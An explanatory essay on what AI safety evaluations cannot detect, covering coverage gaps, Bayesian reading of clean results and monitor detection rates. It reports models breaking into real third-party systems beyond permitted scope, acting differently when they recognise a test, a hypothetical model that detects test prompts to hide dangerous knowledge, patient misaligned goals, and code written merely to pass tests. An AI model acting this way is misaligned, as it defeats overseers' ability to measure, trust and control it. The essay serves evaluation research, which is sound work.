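# Mapping and documenting what a safety evaluation cannot detect

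## What a safety evaluation examines, and the ways it can miss a danger

A safety evaluation is a test or set of tests that people use to judge whether an AI system could cause harm. Developers run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent non-profits run their own. The results affect whether the developer releases the model, which protections it releases with the model and, in some companies' plans, whether training may continue.

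Every safety evaluation covers only some dangers, under some conditions, with tests of limited power. A verdict such as "no concerning behaviour found" reads much the same whether the tests were broad or narrow. When a developer calls a model safer than the one before, this means that the model scored better on tests somebody built. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". To judge how far to trust a verdict, a reader has to know which dangers the tests could not have detected.

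### What the tests measure

Testing starts from a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by what route, and with what means. For example, someone with no training in biology might use a chatbot to make a dangerous pathogen, or a coding agent with access to a company's servers might delete records in order to finish its task. These threats call for different tests, because the first depends on what the model can do for a person who means harm, and the second on what the model does unasked.

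A capability test measures what a system can do when testers push it as far as they can, while a propensity test measures what it tends to do by default. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, treats this as the most basic distinction in the field. It gives the example of a model that can write malicious code when instructed but never does so otherwise. Testing for either fact would not reveal the other. A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model (trained refusals, filters, monitors, human reviewers) hold when someone tries to get past them. The attacker may be a user or, in what Grey and Segerie call control evaluations, the AI system itself.

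Definitions of "safety evaluation" vary. Anthropic uses "safety eval" only for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm and treats capability tests separately, although the large developers' plans for catastrophic risk rely heavily on capability tests. A broader definition that includes capability tests is more useful for finding blind spots, because any of these tests can miss a danger.

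CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the common evaluation methods in an explainer for policymakers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that evaluators can use to grade many models the same way. In red-teaming, testers try to make the system do what it is supposed to refuse. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Most evaluation today is black-box, meaning that evaluators choose the inputs and read the outputs but do not examine what happens inside the model.

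All of these methods measure harm indirectly. Evaluators can't stage an attack to measure biological risk, so they use a proxy task, a safe substitute whose result they expect to track the danger. For the pathogen scenario, CSET mentions scores on biology questions, or the time a person saves in drafting a plan with the model's help.

Some developers then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. An evaluation supplies some of the evidence. Developers also need to give reasons why that evidence supports the claim, and most blind spots are in those reasons.

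### From threat to decision in four steps

The published safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share a procedure, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out in four steps for a model that already exists:

1. Assess the threat vectors, meaning the routes by which the system could cause harm.
2. Design proxy tasks that estimate how well the system could exploit those routes.
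3. Try to get the model to do the proxy tasks.
4. If it can, trigger an action, such as holding back the release or halting training until the developer has resolved the risk.

In the pathogen example, the evaluators might focus on laboratory troubleshooting because they expect a novice to get stuck there. They write questions about failed experiments and try to get the model's best answers by varying the prompts, providing tools and allowing repeated attempts, which is called elicitation. If the model does well, the developer delays the release until stronger safeguards are in place.

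The procedure has no step for a model that does badly on the tests. In practice the release goes ahead, based on reasoning that Barnett and Thiergart point out nobody states: the evaluators could not make the model perform, so it probably lacks the dangerous capability, so it is safe to deploy. The first inference fails if the testers elicited the model's capabilities poorly or picked the wrong tasks. The second fails if harm arrives by a route that nobody listed at the outset, however good the testing was.

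Passing a capability test shows that a model can do the task, but failing one doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have tested it badly. Grey and Segerie give the example of GPT-4, which seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers gave it suitable scaffolding (software that supplies a model with tools, memory and prompts), after which it played effectively.

Barnett and Thiergart also list the assumptions that would make the inference sound, and doubt that developers can currently justify many of them. They object to using the tests as an argument for safety without stating these assumptions, but they do not conclude that testing is pointless.

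### What counts as a gap

A coverage gap is a threat or condition that matters in deployment and that the evaluation would probably miss if it were present. The chance that the evaluation raises an alarm when the threat is present is called the detection probability. If the evaluation is run on a hundred models that all have the same dangerous tendency and ninety-five set off an alarm, it covers that tendency well. If only four do, the tendency is a coverage gap, and a clean result (one with no alarm) is almost no evidence that the tendency is absent.

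Detection probability doesn't measure how common a danger is. A test may be very good at catching a danger that no model has, for example. Calculating how far a clean result should lower the estimate of the danger requires both numbers. The definition also doesn't specify how low a probability counts as "unlikely". A test that catches half the cases may be good enough for a chatbot that is sometimes rude, but it leaves a very large gap for one that might help with a pathogen.

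People often run gaps together with three other things.

A false negative is an event in which a test runs and misses a danger that is present. A gap is a lasting property of the evaluation, and it exists even if every model so far has been harmless. False negatives can also occur where the evaluation has no significant gap. For example, a test that catches 95 out of 100 dangers still misses five.

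When the US and UK AI safety institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they called their findings preliminary and cited limited time and finite resources, in a passage that Grey and Segerie reproduce. This caveat is fair, but it would apply to any test of any model. Readers can act on a more specific statement that names what the tests would have missed. For example, testers might report that they tried no requests in Swahili, or that they could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of their own) and so would have missed any ability that only fine-tuning brings out.

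Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains once the safeguards are in place, and a developer may understand it perfectly well. For example, a developer might carefully measure a filter, find that it lets through one harmful request in a thousand, and accept that risk. The risk is real, but it is not a gap in the evaluation, because the developer has measured it. A gap is a limit on what people could learn from the evaluation. It adds no harm if the system happens to be benign, but whoever approves the release has no way of knowing whether the system is benign.

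### Five kinds of gap

What all gaps share is a low detection probability. They differ in why it is low, and so in what would raise it.

| Kind of gap | An AI example | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap: nobody examined the threat | Testers try harmful requests in English only, and the product also serves Swahili speakers | Adding the missing test |
| Sensitivity gap: testers examined the threat, but would often miss it | A behaviour turns up once in ten thousand conversations, and the test has two hundred | More runs, stronger elicitation |
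| Proxy gap: the task does not track the danger | A model fails a quiz on laboratory errors, yet could help a user rescue a failed experiment | A better task, or evidence that ties the task to the danger |
| Mismatch gap: the tested system differs from the deployed one | Testers examine a bare chat model, and customers get it with web access and memory | Testing the product as it ships, and again when it changes |
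| Access gap: the evaluators see too little to tell | An outside team with only the public interface cannot check whether the model trained on the test questions | Wider access |

The last three rows could go under sensitivity, since in each of them someone looked for the danger but would often miss it. It makes sense to name them separately because running the same test ten times as often would not help.

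Anthropic discovered a scope gap in its testing in 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems in four incidents during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The earlier tests had missed this behaviour because they did not include the conditions that made it common, not because they were too insensitive to detect it. The 82 percent figure is not an estimate of behaviour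 in ordinary use, since an automated auditor was trying hard to provoke the model and Anthropic does not know how often real users give it an impossible task. Anthropic thinks it likely that other gaps remain.

The search for the incidents was also incomplete at first. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but missed a further batch in which models had access, including the fourth incident. The company then ran a two-stage scan over about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is modest evidence that the scan catches incidents similar to those four.

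Testing in only one language is a plainer example of a scope gap. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download, on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark. The model received the requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. It gave no unsafe answers to the 75 English prompts, but it answered 35 of the 375 prompts in the other languages unsafely, or 9.3 percent. An evaluator who tested only in English would have found no unsafe answers.

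The evidence is weak in places. Gaikwad tested one model and relied on an automatic classifier, whose labels no native speakers checked. The significance test (p = 0.0013) also treats the 375 prompts as independent, but they are the same 75 requests repeated five times. Still, the model leaked in all five languages and not in English, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

Sensitivity gaps arise because language models react to details of wording and layout that no human would notice. Grey and Segerie cite research in which trivial changes to the format of the examples in a prompt moved performance by up to 76 percent. An evaluator who tries only one format may therefore be measuring the effect of that format rather than the model's ability. Testing more formats costs money, and each further dimension, such as another tool, another language or a longer conversation, multiplies the number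 of cases.

A proxy task can overstate or understate a model's ability at the dangerous task, and only understating it can hide a danger. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, a biochemist's essay on reading evaluations as experiments, Batalis (2026) warns that spotting errors planted in written protocols may be a different skill from helping someone work out why a real experiment went wrong. If a model does well on the planted errors but would be no use at the bench, the result is a false alarm, which burdens the developer but hides nothing. If it does badly on them but would be a great help at the bench, the evaluation has a gap. To rule out this gap, Barnett and Thiergart state, success at the proxy has to be necessary for success at the dangerous task. Evaluators with enough expert knowledge of how attackers work can perhaps establish this for human misuse. Barnett and Thiergart do not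 see how anyone could establish it for an AI system acting on its own, because such a system might reach the same end in a way that no human would think of.

Propensity tests also have a proxy problem, because a score may reflect a model's skill at the test rather than how it tends to behave. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes about the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks even though no one can say whether training simply taught the models to game them.

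An evaluation can miss a danger when the deployed system can do more than the tested one. Customers use a model together with its instructions, tools, scaffolding and databases, and a developer can change any of these the week after the evaluation ends. Some differences between the tested and deployed systems don't create a gap. For example, evaluators usually run cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that ship with the product, which makes the test of the model harsher.

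Access gaps differ from other gaps because the evaluators may be unable to say whether anything is missing. An outside team that sees only what a customer sees cannot tell a thorough internal test from a careless one. Some companies have begun to give evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, with the aim of helping evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes such arrangements but warns that they "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack the access or resources they need, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Only the lack of access or resources creates a coverage gap, because an evaluation may have found everything even if its findings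 are ignored.

### Cash machines and pulse oximeters

A definition made for AI should also fit older failures of testing. Gaikwad compares two such failures with AI evaluation, and they are good tests of the definition because the facts about them are established.

In 1992 hundreds of British bank customers went to court over "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine debits that they said they had never made. The banks replied that their systems were never at fault. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, worked as an expert for the plaintiffs. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) draws on his interviews with former bank employees and criminals, victims' statements, and a literature search. The designers of cash-machine security had worried about technically skilled attackers and attacks on the encryption, but most of the fraud came from implementation errors and management failures. For example,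 bank staff stole cards and PINs. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued both through its branches might expect about two such thefts every business day. Only two of the technical attacks he describes had led to losses, and those could as easily count as implementation failures.

Meanwhile, governments were certifying security products. The European scheme aimed to certify that products were free of known technical loopholes. It assumed that banks would install and run them almost without error, and that attackers would have the skills of a signals intelligence agency. A certificate could therefore be accurate but not cover what a bank's clerks might do, which is a scope gap. There was also a mismatch between the standard protection for banks' keys, a tamper-resistant device called a security module, and what banks used. Of at least 1,000 American banks that did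 their own processing, only 300 had installed one by late 1990.

The banks also had their own check, which looked at where disputed withdrawals took place. They reasoned that a fault in computer security would scatter disputes at random across the country, so when the disputes clustered near customers' homes and workplaces, they concluded that customers had been careless. But theft by branch staff clusters in the same places. The check therefore had almost no chance of detecting the most common kind of insider fraud, and the banks took each new case of it as further proof that their systems were sound.

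Anderson was working for one side in a lawsuit and withheld some material for legal reasons, so the survey is neither neutral nor complete. The explanation for the clustering does not depend on the survey's neutrality or completeness, since anyone can check the reasoning.

Pulse oximeters fit the definition a little less well. The device clips to a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people. Gaikwad cites a 2020 report by Sjoding and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which found that occult hypoxemia, dangerously low oxygen that the device reads as normal, was nearly three times as common in Black patients as in white patients.

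This can be called a scope gap because the people who calibrated the device examined the threat, a wrong reading, but hardly examined one condition, dark skin. That is why the definition of a gap has to mention conditions as well as threats. It could equally be called a sensitivity gap, since the results of a few dark-skinned volunteers, averaged with everyone else's, would seldom have revealed the error. Under either name, the remedy is to recruit enough dark-skinned volunteers and report their results separately. Researchers had documented the effect in 2005, but it drew wide attention only fifteen years later, through a prominent journal.

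Both gaps came to light because harm accumulated and someone outside the original testing counted it. That is not an acceptable way to discover a danger whose first instance would be a catastrophe.

### Two models that no black-box test can tell apart

A thought experiment shows the limits of black-box testing in principle. Evaluators want to know whether a model could give serious help with a biological weapon. They have a fixed set of prompts, and they may read the model's answers but not examine its internals.

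Model A contains no useful knowledge, and it answers the test prompts with a mixture of errors and platitudes. Model B contains a great deal of useful knowledge, a complete copy of A, and a component that detects whether a prompt belongs to the test set. B uses the copy to answer test prompts and its own knowledge to answer all others. The two models therefore give identical answers on the test, and any rule that evaluators use to turn answers into a verdict must give both the same one. If harmless A passes, so does B. Adding prompts does not help as long as B can detect that the new ones are part of the test.

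A test can also overstate danger. A look-up table containing only expert answers to every prompt in the test would score as dangerously capable, but it could not help anybody with a question the testers didn't ask.

A finite record of inputs and outputs cannot by itself prove what a system will do with other inputs. That conclusion requires a further assumption, for instance that the model treats test prompts and ordinary prompts alike. Two people who disagree about that assumption can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same clean result, and more results of the same kind will not resolve their disagreement.

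The construction gives no information about how likely it is that anything like model B exists or that training would ever produce one. It also doesn't show that black-box results are worthless. Doctors are right to use the results of drug trials, even though every trial rests on some assumption that next year's patients will resemble this year's.

In this construction, B depends on recognising the test. If the evaluators drew their prompts at random from real traffic, B could not tell the test from ordinary use, and whatever it did often in use it would also do often in the test. (Something it did once in a million conversations would still be missed.) Evaluators cannot wait for a real user to make the rare dangerous request, so they have to invent it, and invented requests tend to be recognisable. The UK's AI Security Institute met this problem when it tested several Claude models for sabotage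 of safety research. It found no sabotage. When it ran real deployment tasks through its testing tool, the models could not reliably tell them from the original deployment data. But the safety-relevant scenarios, which the tool had generated and on which the finding most depended, remained somewhat recognisable.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's re-creation of its cybersecurity incidents, the two newest models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had described the environment as a simulation. Anthropic concedes that they were correct, and the belief seems to have made harmful actions more likely. A test that a model recognizes can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and both the direction and the size of the error are hard to know.

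Wider access would make B's switch easier to find. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators who test for misuse may need more access than any attacker will have, including fine-tuning and versions of the model without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored interface. Fine-tuning might well remove B's switch. Examining B's internals might expose the switch directly, which is one hope behind interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Grey and Segerie doubt that anyone can yet understand a model well enough from its internals, and until that changes they see a firm upper limit on how much safety evaluations can guarantee. Inspection also assumes that the people looking would recognize the switch if they saw it.

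## What a clean result supports

A clean result can lower the estimated probability of a danger without ruling it out. The size of the reduction depends mostly on how likely the test is to detect the danger if it exists, and rough numbers for the test are enough to estimate it.

### How far a clean result moves the odds

The calculation uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

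odds after a clean result = odds before × (chance of a clean result if the threat is present ÷ chance of a clean result if it is absent)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio, (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f). Here d is the detection probability and f is the false-alarm rate, which is how often the evaluation raises an alarm about a model without the threat.

Suppose evaluators initially put the chance that a model has some dangerous tendency at 10 percent. Their test detects the tendency 80 percent of the time when it is present and has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The ratio of the probability of a clean result with the tendency to the probability without it is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the initial odds of 1/9 by 0.21 gives 0.023, a probability of about 2.3 percent. Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the tendency, and 20 of those pass the test.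 Of the 900 without it, 855 pass, so 20 of the 875 models that pass have the tendency.

| Detection probability | Chance of the threat after a clean result, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 34.5% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| 5% (nobody examined the threat) | 10% | 50% |

The last row has 5 percent rather than zero because an evaluation that does not test for the threat still raises false alarms at its usual rate, whether or not the threat is present. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a clean result does not change the probability of the threat.

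The false-alarm rate has little direct effect on what a clean result supports. With an 80 percent detection probability, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent moves the probability that a problem is present after a clean result only from 2.3 to 2.7 percent. Frequent false alarms do more damage indirectly, because people who have seen many of them start to explain real alarms away. The relevant detection probability is therefore that of the whole procedure, including the person who decides whether an alarm was real.

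Ratios from successive tests multiply if the tests fail independently. Two clean results at 80 percent lower the 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. The second test adds almost no evidence if it misses the same cases as the first, which may happen when one team builds both from the same list of dangers.

Evaluators can rarely look up a test's detection probability, and the most direct way to estimate it is to plant examples of the danger and see how many the test finds. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, which assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that lead to a later catastrophe, reports detection rates for a monitor that reads what coding agents do inside the company. The monitor caught 91 percent of 187 synthetic attacks, 98 percent of 46 attacks in one set from outside researchers, all 37 in another, and all 5 real sessions that testers had altered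 by hand.

Those figures describe only what the monitor reads. For most employees, it runs on at least a tenth of code edits and commands. It flags around 10,000 items a week. A second model discards likely false positives, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had tested the monitor in this way but not the second model. The chance that a person sees a harmful session is the product of its chances of getting through each stage. A monitor that reads half of all harmful sessions and catches 91 percent of those catches less than 46 percent overall.

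### When absence of evidence counts

Medical trials that are too small also have this problem. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against reading "not significant" as "no difference". In one of their examples, a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding, the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. That gave them about a 5 percent chance of a significant result if a worthwhile difference existed, yet they concluded that the treatments were equally effective. That chance is no higher than the false-alarm rate that such trials conventionally accept, so by the formula above their clean result gave almost no evidence against a worthwhile difference.

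The title is a slogan that is false if taken literally. The philosopher Elliott Sober used the same likelihood reasoning in 2009 to show that if a hypothesis makes some piece of evidence more probable, failing to find that evidence must count at least slightly against the hypothesis. The slogan persists because the amount is often too small to matter. A failed search is strong evidence if searchers would very probably have found what they were looking for had it been there, and nearly worthless if they would very probably have missed it.

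Sober also used an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which a scientist studies sea life with a net whose mesh is two inches wide and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. The catch would look the same whether the sea was full of small fish or had none, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1, however many times the scientist uses the net. When an onlooker objects, the scientist replies that whatever the net cannot catch is outside the science of fish. A developer who defines "dangerous capability" as a score above some threshold on the developer's own tests excludes, in much the same way, any capability those tests cannot detect.

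### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo (2025) sets a stricter standard for evidence. The data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would have done less well if it were false. Mayo calls that probability the severity of the test. In the worst case, which Mayo calls "bad evidence, no test" in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the method was practically certain to agree with the claim and had little or no ability to find a flaw in it.

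The book's example is a cancer study in which researchers at Duke University built a model to predict which chemotherapy would help a patient. They tested it on samples that they should have held back from training. According to a student who raised the alarm, they removed over half the samples and kept only those that fitted best. More than 100 patients signed up for trials based on the model. When two researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance. An AI developer could make the same mistake in good faith by looking at the scores and then dropping awkward test items as badly worded.

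A claim can be probable without having been severely tested. A small model that drafts restaurant menus probably wouldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, even if nobody has tested it for that. A reader who sees "low risk" in a report can't tell from those words alone how much of the confidence came from the evaluation and how much preceded it.

Mayo thinks that likelihood ratios miss part of this. A ratio compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. It does not account for how someone selected the data, or for other possible hypotheses. For example, seeing a white swan is infinitely more probable if 90 percent of swans are white than if all swans are black, but it hardly tests the 90 percent figure.

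Both complaints apply to safety evaluations. Suppose a developer runs the 80 percent test ten times with small variations and publishes one clean run. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model would produce at least one clean run 89 percent of the time, so the published result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10 percent to 9. A reader who knows about the other nine runs gets 9 percent from Bayes' rule, while a reader who doesn't gets 2.3 percent. A Bayesian can fairly reply that the rule is sound and the second reader was missing data. Both sides should ask the developer how many runs it did and how it chose the one it published.

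Treating "the threat is present" as one hypothesis can leave others out, because it usually covers several forms of the threat. A single detection probability for all of them is an average that may include a form the test cannot detect at all.

### Zero failures in n trials

Many clean results are counts, in which evaluators tried n prompts and saw no unsafe answer. If the true rate of unsafe answers is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence:

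p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and recommends it for judging how strongly an absence of reports supports a conclusion of absence.

After 75 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.9 percent. One could still claim a much lower rate, but the trials have barely tested that claim. If the true rate were 1 percent, 75 trials would produce at least one failure only 53 percent of the time, and if it were 0.1 percent, only 7 percent of the time.

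For very small n, the bound is very loose. The monitor that caught 5 altered sessions out of 5 could still be missing up to 45 percent of such sessions, and after one clean run the failure rate could still be as high as 95 percent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) includes a case that shows why this matters in practice. An internal research model that had broken into a company's systems stopped unprompted after identifying the target as real. Anthropic called the pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but said it would need more testing to be confident. When it later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack on most other attempts.

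The bound also holds only for the population that the trials came from. In Gaikwad's multilingual experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, which bounds the English rate at 3.9 percent. The same requests drew between 5 and 8 unsafe answers in each of the five other languages, a rate of 9.3 percent overall. The English bound is still valid. If the English rate had been 9.3 percent, 75 clean answers in a row would happen only about once in 1,500 attempts, so the English test was very likely to detect a leak of that size in English, but it could not detect one in Swahili because it included no Swahili prompts.

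The 75 English prompts do not represent English requests in general. Gaikwad drew them at random from two parts of HarmBench, a list of requests fixed in advance, so the bound covers only requests like those on the list. It does not cover long conversations or harms that HarmBench's makers never thought of. The result also depends on the mix of requests. In the five other languages, HarmBench's standard requests drew unsafe answers in 11 of 250 cases (4.4 percent), while its contextual requests, which come with a passage of supporting text, drew them in 24 of 125 (19 percent). A list with more contextual requests would have produced a higher overall rate of unsafe answers from the same model.

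The figures for the other languages are uncertain because they depend on machine translation and an automatic classifier. When Gaikwad required agreement between two translators, the rates moved by at most 2.4 percentage points, but the study has no such check on the classifier. The 24 percent rate for contextual requests in Yoruba rests on only six answers. Gaikwad regards the rates as a lower bound, because requests written for local speakers would probably get past the protections more often. That seems too confident, since a classifier that wrongly flags Yoruba text would raise the rates. Classifier errors also affect the English result. If the classifier misses one unsafe answer in five, the upper bound on unsafe answers rises from 3.9 to 4.9 percent.

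Gaikwad left out another 25 requests for copyrighted text. The model would recite English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so a clean score in Yoruba would have shown only that it was bad at the language.

### Failure rates too low to test

By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a million trials takes about three million clean trials. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this kind of reasoning to life-critical software, such as aircraft controls, where designers may aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand test rigs running side by side would still take 340 years, and Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish such rates.

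Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose testers initially consider every failure rate equally plausible, then watch a system run for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs for a further s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s). After one year without failure, the chance of another such year is therefore one half, and the chance of another 100 years is about 1 percent. Anyone who wants to claim more needs grounds other than the clean record, such as knowledge of how the system works.

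AI testers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run millions of conversations at once, but AI systems are also used at a large scale. For a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day, fewer than one serious failure a day means a failure rate below one in a hundred million. Showing this would take 300 million clean tests. The tests would have to come from the same mix of conversations as real use, and a grader would have to read every answer and recognise any failure. Testers can, and usually should, search for the worst cases instead of sampling ordinary ones, but the number of failures they find that way does not estimate how often users will meet them.

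### No warning signs in earlier models

Anthropic uses a clean record as evidence in its February 2026 case for Claude Opus 4.6. The claim is that the model has no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that it would pursue consistently across many situations. Part of the case is an argument from experience:

1. Earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, went into wide use, some of it high-stakes.
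2. If any of them had been consistently pursuing harmful goals, people would probably have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody saw any.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 is similar to Claude Opus 4.5 in its training and its capabilities.
5. So Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have such goals.

No one disputes that the models are widely used, so the argument depends mostly on whether people would have noticed misbehaviour, which is a question of detection probability. Anthropic cites its own monitoring, user complaints, and the dozens of researchers looking for serious misbehaviour in its models at any given time. These checks would probably catch a model that pursued its goals clumsily, but they would be much less likely to catch one that had decided it could not risk exposure and was waiting, a possibility Anthropic itself raises.

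To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the initial 10 percent consists of 8 percent for clumsy misalignment and 2 percent for the patient kind. Suppose also that the watchers would notice the clumsy kind 95 percent of the time, and would react to the patient kind no more often than to a harmless model. A clean record then lowers the total from 10 percent to about 2.6 percent. But the patient kind is now slightly more likely than before and makes up over four-fifths of the remaining risk, so further clean years would hardly reduce the total.

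Anthropic answers that models would be very unlikely to become so patient without some less competent failures along the way. It accepts that this makes the argument depend on progress in small steps. It says that nobody can use the argument to declare all future models safe, and it lists changes that the report's reasoning would not cover, such as giving a new model five times as much reinforcement learning as the previous one.

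Incidents disclosed later in 2026 are a reason to put the detection probability lower. In September, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems during a cybersecurity test in January. The incident was already in Anthropic's own transcripts when the February report came out, but the company did not discover it until August. In the February report, Anthropic also expected that affected users would report a significant share of highly consequential incidents where it was not monitoring directly. Claude models broke into three organisations in the incidents disclosed in July. Anthropic had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed.

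This does not refute the February conclusion. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in the incidents it has studied closely, although its look at the January incident is only preliminary. All of the incidents also took place in test environments, where no customers or outside researchers were watching. Still, a model quietly pursuing its own goal would be harder to notice than a break-in.

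There is also some reason to doubt that models behave similarly. In Anthropic's re-creation of the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for its predecessor, Mythos 5, so the earlier model's record would have been a poor guide to this behaviour in the later one.

Anthropic has better evidence for its testing in general. According to Anthropic, the ordinary faults it saw in deployed models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code that merely satisfied the tests, had generally shown up before release. This is a check on detection probability, but only for faults common enough for people to see in ordinary use. Anthropic combines this argument from experience with a direct assessment of the model and evidence that the model could not hide its goals from that assessment, and says that none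 of the three is sufficient by itself.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

The first search for the cybersecurity incidents, in July 2026, also gave a clean result for nearly everything it covered. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, but the search left out the batch that held the fourth incident. Anthropic attributes the omission to its reliance on an AI agent for the search, which it chose because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Reading the covered transcripts more carefully would not have revealed that incident. The break-in rate of about one run in 23,500 applies only to the runs Anthropic searched.

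The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity. This shows that none exist only if its 481 million transcripts include every place where one could have happened, but they include only "many" of the non-cybersecurity evaluations. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for further review. The search didn't examine the other 98 percent any further, so it would have missed an incident that left no such sign.

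Claude read the 9.2 million, so the wide search could find only the incidents that Claude recognised, and it may have missed some. Anthropic reports that a different set of monitors, which also read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation was persuasive. The wide search did find that incident.

The scan found all four known incidents, but by the zero-failure formula, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 percent. The scan's designers also knew what the four looked like, which made them easier to find than unknown incidents would be. Planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan found would give a much better estimate of the miss rate.

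But even a mediocre search would probably find something if there were many more incidents. If the transcripts contained ten more, and the scan had an independent 50 percent chance of catching each, it would miss all ten about once in a thousand times. If they contained only one more, it would miss it half the time. The result is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's records do not contain dozens of similar break-ins, but poor evidence that they do not contain a fifth.

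### Lower bounds without upper bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that success on a capability test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but failure does not set an upper bound. They hold that this will remain true for as long as evaluators judge capabilities from observed behaviour, because evaluators have no principled method for telling whether they have drawn out the best a model can do.

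On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in programs. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent when allowed several. Treating the first score as a ceiling would have underestimated the model by a factor of twenty.

Treating a high score as a lower bound on a model's ability requires an assumption about the test, just as interpreting a failure does. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highly on a 2025 mathematics competition without writing out any reasoning, but Anthropic attributes the score to leaked questions. On a benchmark that had not leaked, the model could work silently only on problems that take a person about three minutes. The high score established that the model could answer the competition questions, but it was evidence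 of silent reasoning only if those questions had not leaked. Barnett and Thiergart accept that success on a test may not carry over to other settings, so success and failure differ less as evidence than the term "lower bound" suggests.

Those who make the claim about upper bounds concede that evaluators can judge the risk of misuse by learning the most an attacker could get out of a model, without knowing the most the model could ever do. This concession is the best reply to their claim. If evaluators have more skill and wider access than the attackers and still cannot produce the dangerous result, the attackers will probably fail too. In the odds formula, the detection probability is then high, so the clean result is strong evidence and does not need to be proof.

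Barnett and Thiergart agree with this in principle but set demanding conditions, and they think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to bring out a model's full ability. A team that can outdo amateurs may not outdo a government, and if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, attackers can do everything the evaluators could. The ceiling can also rise after testing, as GPT-4 Turbo went from 5 percent to 100 percent without any change to the model. An accurate claim would be that attackers of a stated kind, using methods known at the time of testing, probably could not have got the model to do a stated task.

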